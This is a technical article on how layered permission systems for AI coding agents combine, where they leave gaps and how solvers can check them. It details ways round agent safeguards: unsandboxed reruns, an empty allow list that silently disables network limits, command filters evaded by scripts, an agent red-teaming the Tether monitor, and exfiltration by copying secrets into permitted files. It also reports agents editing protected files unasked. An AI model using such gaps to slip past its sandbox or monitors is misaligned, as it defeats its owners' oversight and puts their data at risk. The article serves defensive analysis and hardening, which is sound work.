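Claude Code's rules are a form of deny-overrides with an extra verdict, "ask", between "deny" and "allow", and seccomp extends this to eight verdicts. The choice between deny-overrides and permit-overrides makes no difference for Kubernetes policies, because none of them can return "deny". FACPL also has an algorithm for cases where only one policy should apply. It returns an error if two do, which would suit an owner who considers any overlap a mistake.

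A FACPL verdict can come with obligations, which are actions the enforcing component must carry out, such as writing to a log. If it can't carry them out, the decision it enforces may differ from the verdict it received. The allow set can therefore depend on whether the logging system is working, which is easy to miss when reading only the rules.

### Writing a stack as an expression

A real stack nests these combinations. The harness may use deny-overrides internally, the proxy may permit anything that at least one of its rules allows, and an action may need permission from both. Policy algebras are notations for writing such a structure as one expression.

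Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati (2002), in *An Algebra for Composing Access Control Policies*, treat a policy as a set of permissions, each consisting of a subject, an object and an action. Their operators include union, intersection and subtraction, and others that restrict a policy to part of the system or let one policy override another there. The earlier equations for layers in series and in parallel need only intersection and union. With subtraction, an owner can also write an organisation-wide prohibition:

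allowed = (harness ∩ proxy) − prohibited

The drawback is that a permission is either in the set or absent from it, so a proxy that forbids uploads to a server has the same set as one whose author never considered that server. This may not matter for enforcement, but a reviewer looking for conflicts would like to know whether the omission was deliberate.

*Access Control via Belnap Logic* (Bruns and Huth, 2011) distinguishes conflicts from gaps. In its language, a policy returns grant, deny, conflict or unspecified. "Conflict" means that policies have given opposite answers, whereas FACPL's "indeterminate" signals an error. The four values come from a logic by the philosopher Nuel Belnap, which arranges them in two orders. One order runs from deny to grant, with the other two values in between. The other ranks the values by how much information they carry, with "unspecified" at the bottom,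 grant and deny above it, and "conflict" at the top.

Each order gives its own ways to combine verdicts. In the first order, the lower of "grant" and "deny" is "deny", which is also the result under deny-overrides, and the higher is "grant". In the information order, the lowest value that includes both verdicts is "conflict".

A checker for an agent stack could use both orders. It would first combine the layers by information to list every action on which they disagree, then apply deny-overrides to determine what the stack actually does. Bruns and Huth show how to reduce questions such as "can this policy ever return a conflict?" to ordinary logical formulas that a program can check. The owner would still have to identify which disagreements are deliberate.

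### When an added rule widens access

Owners edit their rules constantly, so it would help to know in advance which kinds of edit cannot open a gap. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) defined several properties that offer this kind of assurance in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*. They call a combining algorithm monotonic if adding a policy never turns a grant into a refusal. Permit-overrides is monotonic, but deny-overrides and first-applicable are not, because a new deny rule can cancel an existing permission.

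Monotonicity protects required actions. Preventing gaps requires the reverse guarantee, that an addition never turns a refusal into a grant. None of the three algorithms guarantees this for every addition, because a new permit rule can cover a request that no rule covered before. Under deny-overrides, adding a deny rule never turns a refusal into a grant. Landlock extends this guarantee to any added ruleset, because a new ruleset can only narrow what a process may do.

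Seccomp nearly offers the same, but its order of precedence allows an exception because referring a call to a supervisor ranks above notifying a tracer. Suppose a tracer has been vetting certain calls, and a new filter refers the same calls to a supervisor. The kernel no longer notifies the tracer of those calls, and if the supervisor is more lenient, the process can do more than before.

The name of a list can also mislead people about whether a new entry widens or narrows access. The first Kubernetes policy that selects a pod narrows the pod's access, even though the policy contains only allow rules. Later policies can only widen that access, and deleting the last remaining one removes every restriction. In Claude Code, a deny-list entry that begins with an exclamation mark widens access by making an exception to earlier denials of file access in the same source. Anthropic's example blocks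 all files ending in ".env" except "sample.env".

An allow list may not limit anything. According to Anthropic, if a developer allows only the read tool but runs the agent in bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code still approves shell commands and edits, because the list only identifies tools that need no approval, and in this mode almost nothing needs it.

Claude Code users can install extensions called mods, some of which answer permission checks. Such a mod can approve a call even if a deny rule refuses it, unless the machine has managed settings or the user has logged in through a team or enterprise account.

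A rule in one layer can also affect another layer. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. Anthropic notes that an allow rule for the command also approves the rerun, so the command runs unsandboxed without a prompt. The owner may have added the rule only to avoid interruptions. The series equation treats the harness and the sandbox as independent, so a checker that relied on it would still count the sandbox's restrictions even though they no longer apply to the rerun. An owner can prevent the rerun by turning off unsandboxed retries.

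### When leaving something out widens access

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call a policy language safe if an incomplete request gets access only when the complete request would have got it. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, studied a similar property with an example about reviewing documents. An organisation doesn't want Austrian members to review a document that another Austrian submitted. Its members are either French, Austrian or both. The organisation could write its policy in two ways:

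1. Deny access to Austrians and allow everyone else.
2. Allow access to French citizens and deny everyone else.

Under the first policy, a person with both nationalities can't review the document unless they conceal their Austrian nationality. Griesmayer and Morisset call a policy resistant if concealing attributes never gains someone access they would otherwise be denied. In their notation, a request q is a set of attributes, and q′ ⊆ q is the same request with some attributes left out. A policy is resistant if it permits q whenever it permits such a q′.

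The second policy is resistant, but it lets a person with both nationalities review the document even if they disclose both, which the organisation wanted to prevent. Resistance shows that hiding information won't help an attacker, but it doesn't show that the policy is correct.

Griesmayer and Morisset built a tool that searches for a request that breaks resistance and, if it finds none, for a machine-checked proof that no such request exists. Any request or proof it finds is correct, but sometimes it finds neither.

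The same problem arises with agents' tool calls, because they have optional parameters. Claude Code's deny and ask rules can match the value of a parameter, for example the model that a subagent should use. If the agent omits the parameter, no such rule matches, even one with a wildcard for the value. An owner therefore can't forbid the default model with this kind of rule alone. Anthropic doesn't offer parameter matching in allow rules, reasoning that one acceptable value doesn't show that the whole call is safe.

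### Failing open and failing closed

An enforcement point must either run an action or refuse it, even if the verdict is "not applicable" or "indeterminate". In those cases, it fails closed if it refuses the action and fails open if it runs it. FACPL makes this choice an explicit setting. Deny-biased enforcement refuses any action that isn't clearly permitted, and permit-biased enforcement runs any action that isn't clearly denied.

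A stack can lose a denial when it combines verdicts. Griesmayer and Morisset describe two versions of "and" for combining verdicts when one of them is undefined. Under the strong version, "deny" combined with an undefined verdict is still "deny". Under the weak version, the result is undefined. A stack that used the weak version and failed open, allowing the action when the result was undefined, would carry out an action that one of its layers had explicitly refused.

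"Not applicable" and "indeterminate" results also need separate decisions. "Not applicable" often means that nobody thought of the action, while "indeterminate" means that an error prevented a check the owner wanted. Seccomp fails closed on such errors. If a filter returns an action that the kernel doesn't recognise, the kernel kills the process, and if a filter refers a call to a supervisor that isn't there, the call fails.

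Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command, but if its sandbox can't start because a package is missing or the platform is unsupported, it runs commands without the sandbox by default. The "failIfUnavailable" setting makes it exit instead. Devin refuses to start in the same situation. That is safer, but Devin's documentation acknowledges that Windows users can't run the command-line agent if their organisation requires the sandbox.

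OpenShell also fails closed in some cases and open in others. If a policy file on disk fails validation, OpenShell falls back to a restrictive default. With the default Landlock setting, "best_effort", though, it logs a warning and starts the agent without Landlock if the kernel doesn't support it. NVIDIA recommends this setting for most deployments because container images differ in which directories they have. Skipping one missing directory is harmless, since the policy lists what the agent may access and a skipped entry grants nothing. But if none of the listed directories can be opened, OpenShell also continues without Landlock. The alternative setting, "hard_requirement", stops the sandbox from starting in all these cases.

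Asking the user is a third option, but it only works if somebody is there to answer. For unattended agents, Docker has a "restricted" mode that runs calls it labels safe and denies any other call that no rule covers. Docker describes its permissions as a defence against accidental operations and recommends a sandbox for real isolation.

Whether a mistake makes a guard too strict or too lenient can also depend on which list contains it. Blaxel's *Proxy domains* describes a proxy that treats a malformed pattern as a literal domain name, so that a typing error "fails safe and matches nothing extra". This is true for the list of allowed domains, but in the list of forbidden domains, the same error means that the proxy doesn't block traffic the owner meant to block.

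### The empty allow list

An empty allow list is an especially risky default because programs interpret it in opposite ways. Taken literally, it permits nothing, but many programs assume the owner hasn't configured the restriction and permit everything. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* documents both interpretations in one settings file. An empty list of allowed domains lets sandboxed commands reach any domain that isn't explicitly denied, and an empty list of readable paths works the same way. An empty list of writable paths, however, limits writing to the working directory. Blaxel's proxy also permits every domain that isn't forbidden when its allow list is empty. In either system, an owner who removes allowed domains one by one tightens the policy until the last removal, which permits every domain that isn't explicitly denied.

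Anthropic accidentally shipped this fault in sandbox-runtime, the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox is built on. GitHub's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* (2025), an advisory from 4 December, states that the package did not properly enforce its network restrictions if the policy configured no allowed domains, so code in the sandbox could make network requests outside it. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

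The advisory rates the severity as low. The consequences could still be serious for an owner who had left out all domains because the agent was supposed to have no network access, since the policy meant to be the strictest gave the weakest protection. Adding a single harmless domain would have restored the restriction.

Checking the policy file could not have revealed this bug, because the file was correct and the program misapplied it. A checker that assumed an empty list permits nothing would have reported that the sandbox had no network access. To find the bug, the owner would have had to try connecting from inside the sandbox. Anthropic now publishes a few commands for testing the sandbox and advises users to have Claude run them, because commands that users type into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox.

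## How can layers that see different things be put into one model?

An owner who has read every layer's rules correctly still can't work out the stack's allow set, because the rules apply to different kinds of things. Claude Code's rules apply to commands, Landlock's to directories and ports, and a proxy's to domain names. The series equation takes the intersection of the layers' allow sets, but a set of commands and a set of domain names have no members in common, so the owner first has to translate the allow sets into sets of the same kind of thing.

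### What each layer sees of one upload

Suppose an agent runs curl, a common program for web requests, to send the file report.txt to the approved ingestion service over an encrypted connection. Each layer gets a different part of this event:

| Layer | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness's permission rules | The text of the command | The file's contents, and anything the command does that its text doesn't show |
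| Seccomp | The number of each system call and its raw arguments | File names, server addresses and data |
| Landlock | The file that curl opens and the port it connects to | The server and the data |
| Proxy that can't decrypt | The destination and the protocol | The rest of the request |
| Proxy that can decrypt | The full address, headers and body | Which file the data came from |

Seccomp misses so much because many arguments are only memory addresses. When curl opens the file, it passes the kernel the address where the file's name is stored, and a seccomp filter cannot follow that address. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that this restriction is deliberate. If filters could read the name, a program might change it after the check but before the kernel uses it.

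Landlock can identify the file a program is opening, but its network rules apply to TCP or UDP ports (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). A rule that permits connections to the usual port for encrypted web traffic therefore permits them to every server.

A proxy cannot read encrypted requests without extra setup. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes whose network layer decides whether to allow a connection based on its destination, protocol, DNS lookup and, where needed, the server's identity in the encryption protocol. To read encrypted traffic too, the operators had to install their own certificate authority in each sandbox so that programs would accept the proxy in place of the real server.

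Two layers can also get different versions of the same fact. Singh and Srinivasa point out that a guard on tool calls receives a path as the agent wrote it, while the sandbox acts on the path it resolves to, which is different if the agent's path is an alias for another file. A layer may also be able to check more than its current rules do. They add that a guard may have the body of a request available even though its rule checks only the destination.

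### Observation maps

The common currency is the effect. Let E be the set of effects the owner cares about, described in enough detail to separate the required ones from the forbidden ones. An observation map says what a layer sees of each effect. For layer i, it is a function

Oᵢ : E → Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is the set of things the layer can observe, such as domain names. The layer's rules pick out a subset Vᵢ of these observations that it allows. The effects it lets through are the inverse image of that subset:

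Aᵢ = Oᵢ⁻¹(Vᵢ) = { e ∈ E : Oᵢ(e) ∈ Vᵢ }

The layer allows an effect if it allows what it sees of that effect. Every Aᵢ is now a set of effects, so the earlier equations for layers in series and in parallel apply unchanged.

For example, a proxy rule that names only the ingestion service is broader than it looks, because its inverse image contains every delivery to that service, including delivery of the secret.

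Writing down the map is usually harder than applying it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) says the difficulties of a permission layer "are less about rules than about reading", meaning that the layer must interpret a command as the shell will and a path as the sandbox will. *ClawLess* (2026), which turns a formal policy into checks on system calls, has a similar problem at a lower level. Its policy has simple permissions such as "read" and "write", but several system calls can read a file, and one call may need different permissions depending on its arguments.

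*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes this to the lack of fixed layers in agent systems. An operating system can restrict which files a browser writes, and the browser controls which cookies go to which site, so each layer has the information it needs for its decisions. An agent's tools range from simple commands to whole programming languages, and no single point has the right information for all of them.

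### Twelve requests worked in full

In a small example of the method, an agent can make requests with two programs, git and curl. Each request goes to the code repository, a package registry or some other server, and carries either public data or a secret. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible requests.

The owner requires two of the twelve requests: git sending public data to the repository and curl sending public data to the registry. The owner forbids the eight that carry a secret or go to any other server, and neither requires nor forbids the remaining two.

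Three layers run in series. The harness sees only the program and allows git. The proxy sees only the destination and allows the repository and the registry. A payload scanner sees the data and blocks secrets, but it can't read git traffic, so it sees every git request only as "unreadable". Those requests get through only if the scanner allows traffic it can't read.

| Request | Owner's wish | Harness | Proxy | Scanner | If unreadable is allowed | If unreadable is denied |
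|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| git, repository, public | Required | Allow | Allow | Unreadable | Passes | Blocked, conflict |
| git, repository, secret | Forbidden | Allow | Allow | Unreadable | Passes, gap | Blocked |
| git, registry, public | Neither | Allow | Allow | Unreadable | Passes | Blocked |
| git, registry, secret | Forbidden | Allow | Allow | Unreadable | Passes, gap | Blocked |
| git, other, public | Forbidden | Allow | Deny | Unreadable | Blocked | Blocked |
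| git, other, secret | Forbidden | Allow | Deny | Unreadable | Blocked | Blocked |
| curl, repository, public | Neither | Deny | Allow | Allow | Blocked | Blocked |
| curl, repository, secret | Forbidden | Deny | Allow | Deny | Blocked | Blocked |
| curl, registry, public | Required | Deny | Allow | Allow | Blocked, conflict | Blocked, conflict |
| curl, registry, secret | Forbidden | Deny | Allow | Deny | Blocked | Blocked |
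| curl, other, public | Forbidden | Deny | Deny | Allow | Blocked | Blocked |
| curl, other, secret | Forbidden | Deny | Deny | Deny | Blocked | Blocked |

If the scanner allows unreadable traffic, four requests pass. Two of them carry secrets, so there are two gaps. The harness also blocks one required request. If the scanner denies unreadable traffic, nothing passes, because the harness stops every curl request and the scanner stops every git request. There are then no gaps, but both required requests fail.

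Suppose the owner notices that the registry upload fails and adds a host mediator that lets curl reach the registry but doesn't check the data. The agent hands its request to the mediator through a separate tool, so the harness's rule about programs doesn't apply. This adds both the required upload and the same upload with a secret in it to the allow set. If the scanner allows unreadable traffic, the stack no longer blocks any required request, but it now has three gaps.

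| Configuration | Requests that pass | Gaps | Required requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable allowed | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Unreadable denied | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unreadable allowed, with mediator | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Unreadable denied, with mediator | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreadable allowed, no mediator, harness also allows curl | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Allowing curl in the harness, as in the last row, is a better repair than adding the mediator. The upload then goes through the scanner, which can read curl's traffic and stops the secret. The mediator the owner added also fixes the conflict, but on a path where no layer checks the data.

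### When no setting can work

Two gaps remain even after the better repair, and changing the rules can't remove them without blocking something the owner needs. For example, git sending public data to the repository is required, but git sending a secret there is forbidden. In both cases the harness observes "git", the proxy observes "repository" and the scanner observes "unreadable".

Let r be a required effect and f a forbidden one, and suppose that Oᵢ(r) = Oᵢ(f) for every layer i on a path. Each layer's verdict depends only on what it observes, so each layer gives r and f the same verdict. The path's decision depends only on these verdicts, so no deterministic setting of the layers can allow r and block f.

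The proof holds for deny-overrides, permit-overrides and any other rule for combining the layers' verdicts. Making the layers decide at random doesn't help, because r and f would then get through with the same probability.

*AgentKernel* (2026) gives a case from practice in which an agent may write a file because the task calls for it or because somebody has planted a false entry in its memory. The two writes are identical at the system-call boundary, so better system-call rules can't distinguish them.

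The second remaining gap, git sending a secret to the registry, has a slightly different cause. No single required request matches it at all three layers. But the harness has to allow git because of the push to the repository, the proxy has to allow the registry because of the curl upload, and the scanner has to allow unreadable traffic because of the push. Together, the three layers allow a request that nobody needs.

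This leads to an exact condition for layers in series when one refusal is enough to block. Let R be the set of required effects that have to use the path. Every layer must allow whatever it observes of them, so the smallest possible allow set for the path is

A_min = ⋂ᵢ Oᵢ⁻¹(Oᵢ(R))

A forbidden effect f lies outside this set only if at least one layer can tell f apart from every required effect. If no layer can, the owner has to accept the gap, block a required effect or change what the layers can observe.

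Control theorists study a related condition called coobservability. In *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016) call it a fundamental concept for systems with several supervisors that each observe only some of the events. They note that combining two sets of behaviour that have this property may produce a set that lacks it, so there is generally no largest set with the property.

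An agent's owner may therefore have no single best safe configuration. Suppose git should be allowed to contact only the repository, and curl only the registry. A harness that observes only programs and a proxy that observes only destinations can safely permit either pair alone. If they permit both, they also permit git to contact the registry, so the owner would have to choose which task to give up.

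A layer that sees both the program and the server can avoid this choice. In OpenShell, one network entry can let git contact the repository and another can let curl contact the registry. In the 12-request example, that would close the gap at the registry but not the one at the repository. Closing the repository gap requires a layer that can read git traffic.

Layers can also pass information to each other. In *AgentKernel*, a first stage evaluates the tool call using the agent's identity and where its inputs came from. It then computes a list of permitted system calls, which the kernel enforces on that tool's processes. The kernel still can't distinguish a good write from a bad one, but the list it enforces depends on information it couldn't observe itself.

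Another remedy is to move the required effect to a different path, since the limit applies to each path separately. For example, the owner could block all unreadable git traffic in the sandbox and send pushes through a mediator that inspects their contents. This works only if the original path is closed.

### Layers that remember

Some layers base their verdicts on earlier actions as well as the current one. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, show why this can be necessary. In their example, an agent may read a company's inventory and may upload status reports, but it must not upload the inventory. It runs three commands:

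1. Upload the report.
2. Copy the inventory into the report file.
3. Upload the report.

The first and third commands are identical, but the owner wants to allow the first and block the third. A layer that checks only the command's text and keeps no history has to treat them the same way.

Tether tracks sensitive data by attaching a label to every file. The inventory starts as "sensitive" and the report as "public". When the agent copies the inventory into the report, Tether changes the report's label to "sensitive". A rule that allows uploads only of files labeled "public" then blocks the third command. Copying the data through temporary files doesn't get around the rule, because Tether gives each copy the same label.

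To detect copying, Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and records its system calls. It translates them into 11 abstract actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload from a file". Network system calls reveal only a numerical address, so a proxy holds each outgoing request and supplies the domain name, headers and body. Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests only if the policy permits everything observed so far.

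Memory weakens the earlier limit but does not remove it. Suppose the last action is required in one history of n actions, e₁, …, eₙ, and forbidden in another, e′₁, …, e′ₙ. If Oᵢ(eₖ) = Oᵢ(e′ₖ) for every layer i and every step k, no setting can treat the two last actions differently.

The proof is by induction on the actions. Each layer starts in the same state in both histories. At the first action, each layer observes the same thing in both histories, so it gives the same verdict and moves to the same new state. The same argument then applies to each later action. Anything else a layer can consult, such as a clock, counts as part of what it observes.

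So memory helps only if some layer observed an event that distinguishes the two histories. A filter that recorded every upload command but never observed the copying still couldn't tell them apart at step 3. Tether can't detect a malicious change to code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit, because the trace looks like an ordinary edit. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that no formal monitor of this kind can detect such attacks.

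A wrong observation map can also undo the benefit of memory. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether's translation on generated chains of file operations whose data flow they knew. They carried out each step by a randomly chosen mechanism and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also had another agent try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version, which missed hard links (second names for the same file) among other things. After two rounds of repairs, no attempt succeeded. This is good evidence about the mechanisms they tried, but ten tasks can't show that the map is complete.

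### Which way an estimate should err

An owner rarely knows the true allow set A exactly. The documentation may not say what a scanner does with unreadable traffic, or a rule may depend on details of a command that the model leaves out. The owner can still prove things with two estimates, one that is certainly too small or exact and one that is certainly too large or exact:

A⁻ ⊆ A ⊆ A⁺

Let F be the set of forbidden effects and R the set of required ones. Then

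- if A⁺ ∩ F = ∅, the stack has no gaps;
- if R ⊆ A⁻, the stack blocks nothing required.

Showing that there are no gaps requires the large estimate, because an estimate that omits some allowed effects may omit one that is a gap. Showing that nothing required is blocked requires the small estimate, because the large one may include a required effect that the real stack refuses. A tool that computes only one estimate can therefore usually support only one of these claims.

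In the 12-request example without the mediator, suppose the owner doesn't know how the scanner treats unreadable traffic. A⁺ then contains the four git requests to the repository and the registry, and A⁻ is empty. Neither claim can be proved, but the stack definitely blocks the curl upload to the registry, because that request is outside even A⁺.

The two git requests that carry secrets are only possible gaps, and the owner can safely find out whether they are real by pushing public data to the repository. The scanner can't distinguish that push from one that contains a secret, which makes the stack hard to fix but also means that if the public data gets through, a secret would too.

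If every layer's estimate errs on the large side, so do their intersections and unions. Subtraction reverses the direction for the set being subtracted, so an owner who wants a large estimate of "allowed minus prohibited" needs a large estimate of what is allowed and a small one of what is prohibited.

Many command strings can produce the same effect, so the observation map gives a set of strings for each effect. For A⁺, the owner should count the effect as allowed if the filter accepts any of these strings, since the agent may choose that one. For A⁻, the effect counts as allowed only if the filter accepts every string the agent might use.

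A guard can also err on purpose. System calls don't reveal exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether assumes that data went from the first to the second. A guard that overestimates the harm in an action keeps the agent from doing its work, whereas a checker that overestimates what can get through gives the owner false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two collections of recorded coding-agent runs. It stopped all 344 attacks whose actions it could model, but it also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Only 17 of those blocks came from assuming that the agent had read secret files. For example, a search through all files on the machine opens the secret ones even if nobody uses their contents. In most of the other blocked runs, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and an owner might well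 have wanted those edits stopped.

### PolyScope and the policies on an Android phone

Android had the problem of mismatched layers before coding agents did. When an app opens a file, several access policies must all allow it. One uses security labels set by the phone's manufacturer, and another uses Unix users and groups. Manufacturers adjust these policies to fit the apps and services they add, which often introduces mistakes.

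*PolyScope* (Lee, Enck and colleagues, 2020) computes what the combined policies permit. It gives each running program a joint identity made up of its identifiers under all the policies, and does the same for files. It then treats all programs with the same joint identity as one. This loses no information because of the limit described above: the policies can't treat programs differently if they have the same identifiers under every policy. Grouping makes the calculation manageable, since a modern Android system has hundreds of thousands of access rules.

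PolyScope looks for cases where a less trusted app can modify something that a more trusted program may use. Checking only the policies as written would miss many of these cases, because apps can change some permissions themselves. An app can get more permissions from the user, and it can open its own files to a more trusted program to lure that program into using them. Accounting for these changes raised the number of risky cases by 122% to 1,550% across seven Android releases.

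That range is a reason to be wary of modeling an agent's stack from its configuration files alone. If the agent can edit a settings file or change a file's permissions, A⁺ has to include whatever those changes would make possible.

PolyScope also removes cases that other settings rule out, such as those involving files on a read-only file system. This removed between 14% and 21% of the risky cases. Among the rest, Lee and colleagues found two new vulnerabilities by hand. An app could exploit one of them only by first expanding permissions.

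*PolyScope* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the later version, which adds Scoped Storage, a newer Android policy that separates apps' files in shared storage. Because an operation goes ahead only if every policy allows it, the researchers could compute the new policy's allow set separately and intersect it with the others. On Google's Pixel 3a, the number of possible attack operations in shared storage fell from 527 under Android 9, which lacked the policy, to 241 under Android 11.

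The new policy identifies apps by package name, while the Unix policy identifies them by user number, which several packages can share. When they do, PolyScope gives the program all the package names that share its number. This may overstate the program's permissions, which is the right direction of error when looking for attacks. But on some manufacturers' phones, the tool couldn't match as many as 10% of the listed packages to the other policies' identifiers. Those packages' permissions are missing from the result, so finding no gaps on those phones would not have proved that there were none.

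A large estimate also produces a long list of possible attack operations. PolyScope found 11,540 on a OnePlus phone running Android 11, where Lee and colleagues confirmed two vulnerabilities. One would have let an untrusted app replace a system update before the phone installed it. Nobody knows how many of the other operations are harmless, because PolyScope can't determine whether a trusted program ever uses the affected file.

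### Filters that read commands

The observation map is at its worst when a layer has to judge an effect from the text of a command. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. Failures of the harness's guards contributed to 147 reports, in three overlapping groups:

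| Failure | Reports |
|---|---|
| Shell commands escaped the rules for built-in file tools | 77 |
| A filter judged the command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
| A sandbox blocked legitimate work or left files inside it unprotected | 41 |

The filters failed because commands and effects don't match one to one. A filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files doesn't stop a short script that deletes them another way. A routine command to build a project may also run code from a malicious dependency, which could read the user's private keys without any change to the command's text.

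Adding more rules hasn't solved this. Codex had 120 default filter rules in about 4,700 lines of code, and Copilot in the editor VS Code had 122 in about 5,600. Zhong and colleagues conclude that filters on command strings are unreliable because they don't target the commands' effects on files.

Asking the user doesn't add the missing information, because the prompt shows the same text. In one example, Codex asked permission to run a script that replaced a word in one file, and offered to stop asking about the editing command the script used. Accepting that offer would have let the command edit any file in place.

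Most of the reports came from GitHub issues, and people seldom report a filter that worked. An agent did much of the labelling, which the researchers then reviewed. The counts are good evidence of how these guards fail, but they don't measure any product's failure rate.

Zhong and colleagues responded by moving the check into the file system. Their file system, YoloFS, applies its rules to the path a program tries to read or change, whatever command led to it. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. Codex needed equally few decisions with its own sandbox, so YoloFS has a clearer advantage over command prompts than over sandboxes.

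A path rule treats useful and destructive edits to the same file alike. YoloFS therefore holds back all changes until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks where an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the task, and only the user's final review could have caught it.

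## What can a solver prove about the permissions of an agent?

In the 12-request example, an owner can check the stack by reading a table that lists every possible request. Real rules have wildcards, file paths and size limits, so they cover far more requests than anyone could list. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can still check these rules. It decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, and gives an example if they can. The "theories" are the solver's rules for handling things like numbers and text.

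### One query worked in full

Suppose a proxy has two rules, and a deny rule overrides an allow rule:

1. Allow curl to contact any server whose name ends in "reports.example".
2. Deny uploads larger than 10 megabytes.

A request consists of a program p, a server name h and a size n in megabytes. The policy allows it if

P = (p = "curl") ∧ endsWith(h, "reports.example") ∧ ¬(n > 10)

The owner wants data to go only to reports.example and its subdomains, so the forbidden condition is

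F = (h ≠ "reports.example") ∧ ¬endsWith(h, ".reports.example")

The solver checks whether any request satisfies P ∧ F. It might return p = "curl", h = "otherreports.example" and n = 1. This is a counterexample to the owner's belief that the policy is safe. The owner left out a dot, so the policy permits a host name that a stranger could register.

To repair rule 1, the owner replaces its condition on the server with

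(h = "reports.example") ∨ endsWith(h, ".reports.example")

P′ is the repaired policy. Any request that satisfies P′ ∧ F must meet one of these two conditions, but F rules out both. The solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable, which proves that P′ allows no forbidden request.

The same method finds conflicts. If the agent must be able to send reports of up to 50 megabytes to the ingestion service, the required requests are

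R = (p = "curl") ∧ (h = "ingest.reports.example") ∧ (n ≤ 50)

The solver now checks whether any request satisfies R ∧ ¬P′. It might return n = 20, a report that the owner needs to send but rule 2 blocks.

Some constraints, especially those on text, are too hard for a solver, which then runs out of time or returns "unknown". A checking tool should treat either outcome as a failed check. If it reported "no counterexample found", an owner could easily mistake this for a proof.

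Interest in such checks has grown because AI agents now write policies. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a framework that uses Z3, a widely used SMT solver, to check rules written in Google's Common Expression Language. Google worries that an agent may fit a policy to the existing tests, and that the policy will then fail on other inputs.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

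Many owners have no list of forbidden requests but were satisfied with their old policy. They can ask what an edit changes:

newly allowed = P_new ∧ ¬P_old

newly refused = P_old ∧ ¬P_new

This is called change-impact analysis. For the repair above, the first query has no solution and the second returns names like "otherreports.example", so the repair withdrew some access and granted none. If neither query has a solution, the two policies are equivalent, even if they are written differently. An owner can use this to confirm that tidying up a long rule file did not change what it permits.

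Margrave, which Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (2005), did this for XACML policies. Like FIREMAN, it uses decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver. To compare two versions of a policy, it builds a diagram that ends in pairs of verdicts, such as "deny before, permit after". The administrator can then ask which requests lead to a given pair. The case study was the access policy of academic conference-management software.

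Zelkova, an Amazon tool, uses SMT solvers to check the policies that control access to resources in Amazon's cloud, for example to warn customers whose storage is open to the public. Customers don't have to write the forbidden condition, because Amazon supplies a definition of "public". In *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), Neha Rungta of Amazon reports that use grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years. Checking policies with a solver is practical at large scale, at least when one company controls the policy language.

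Cedar, a later policy language from Amazon, excludes loops and has other restrictions so that its policies translate exactly into a solver's constraints. Its developers verified this analysis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. However, Sistla and colleagues point out that Cedar evaluates each request in isolation. In their inventory example, a Cedar rule that allows uploads of the report file still allows them after the agent has copied the inventory into that file.

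Dogwood, which Amazon released in August 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier tool calls, by default within the last 24 hours. A Dogwood rule can refuse to upload a file into which the agent copied the inventory. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file, though, the owner needs a second rule for two copies in a row. With m kinds of copying action, chains of up to k copies take

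m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. For three kinds and four copies, that is already 120. A broader rule could refuse every file written after the agent read the inventory, but this would also block harmless uploads. Sistla and colleagues make this comparison in favour of their own tool, Tether, but the count follows directly from Dogwood's lack of labels on files.

### OpenShell's policy prover

OpenShell applies change-impact analysis while an agent is working. Its optional policy advisor, described in NVIDIA's developer guide as of mid-2026, lets the agent propose a rule to allow a network request that OpenShell has denied. By default, a person outside the sandbox approves or rejects each proposal. If the operator turns on automatic approval, OpenShell accepts a proposal without human review when the policy prover finds nothing wrong with it.

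The prover models which programs can reach which servers and ports, which HTTP methods they can use there, and whether the sandbox has a credential for the server. It also accounts for programs whose traffic the proxy can't inspect, such as ssh and the part of git that transfers data. The model includes rules that come with a service's credentials. For example, attaching a GitHub credential can add rules that aren't in the owner's written policy and that let git read from GitHub.

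Any of four findings stops automatic approval:

| Finding | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Link-local reach | The rule opens an address at which cloud platforms hand out credentials |
| Uninspected traffic with a credential | A program whose traffic the proxy can't inspect gains access to a server for which the sandbox has a credential |
| Wider credentialed reach | A program gains access, with a credential, to a server and port it couldn't reach before |
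| Added capability | A program that already had such access gains a new HTTP method |

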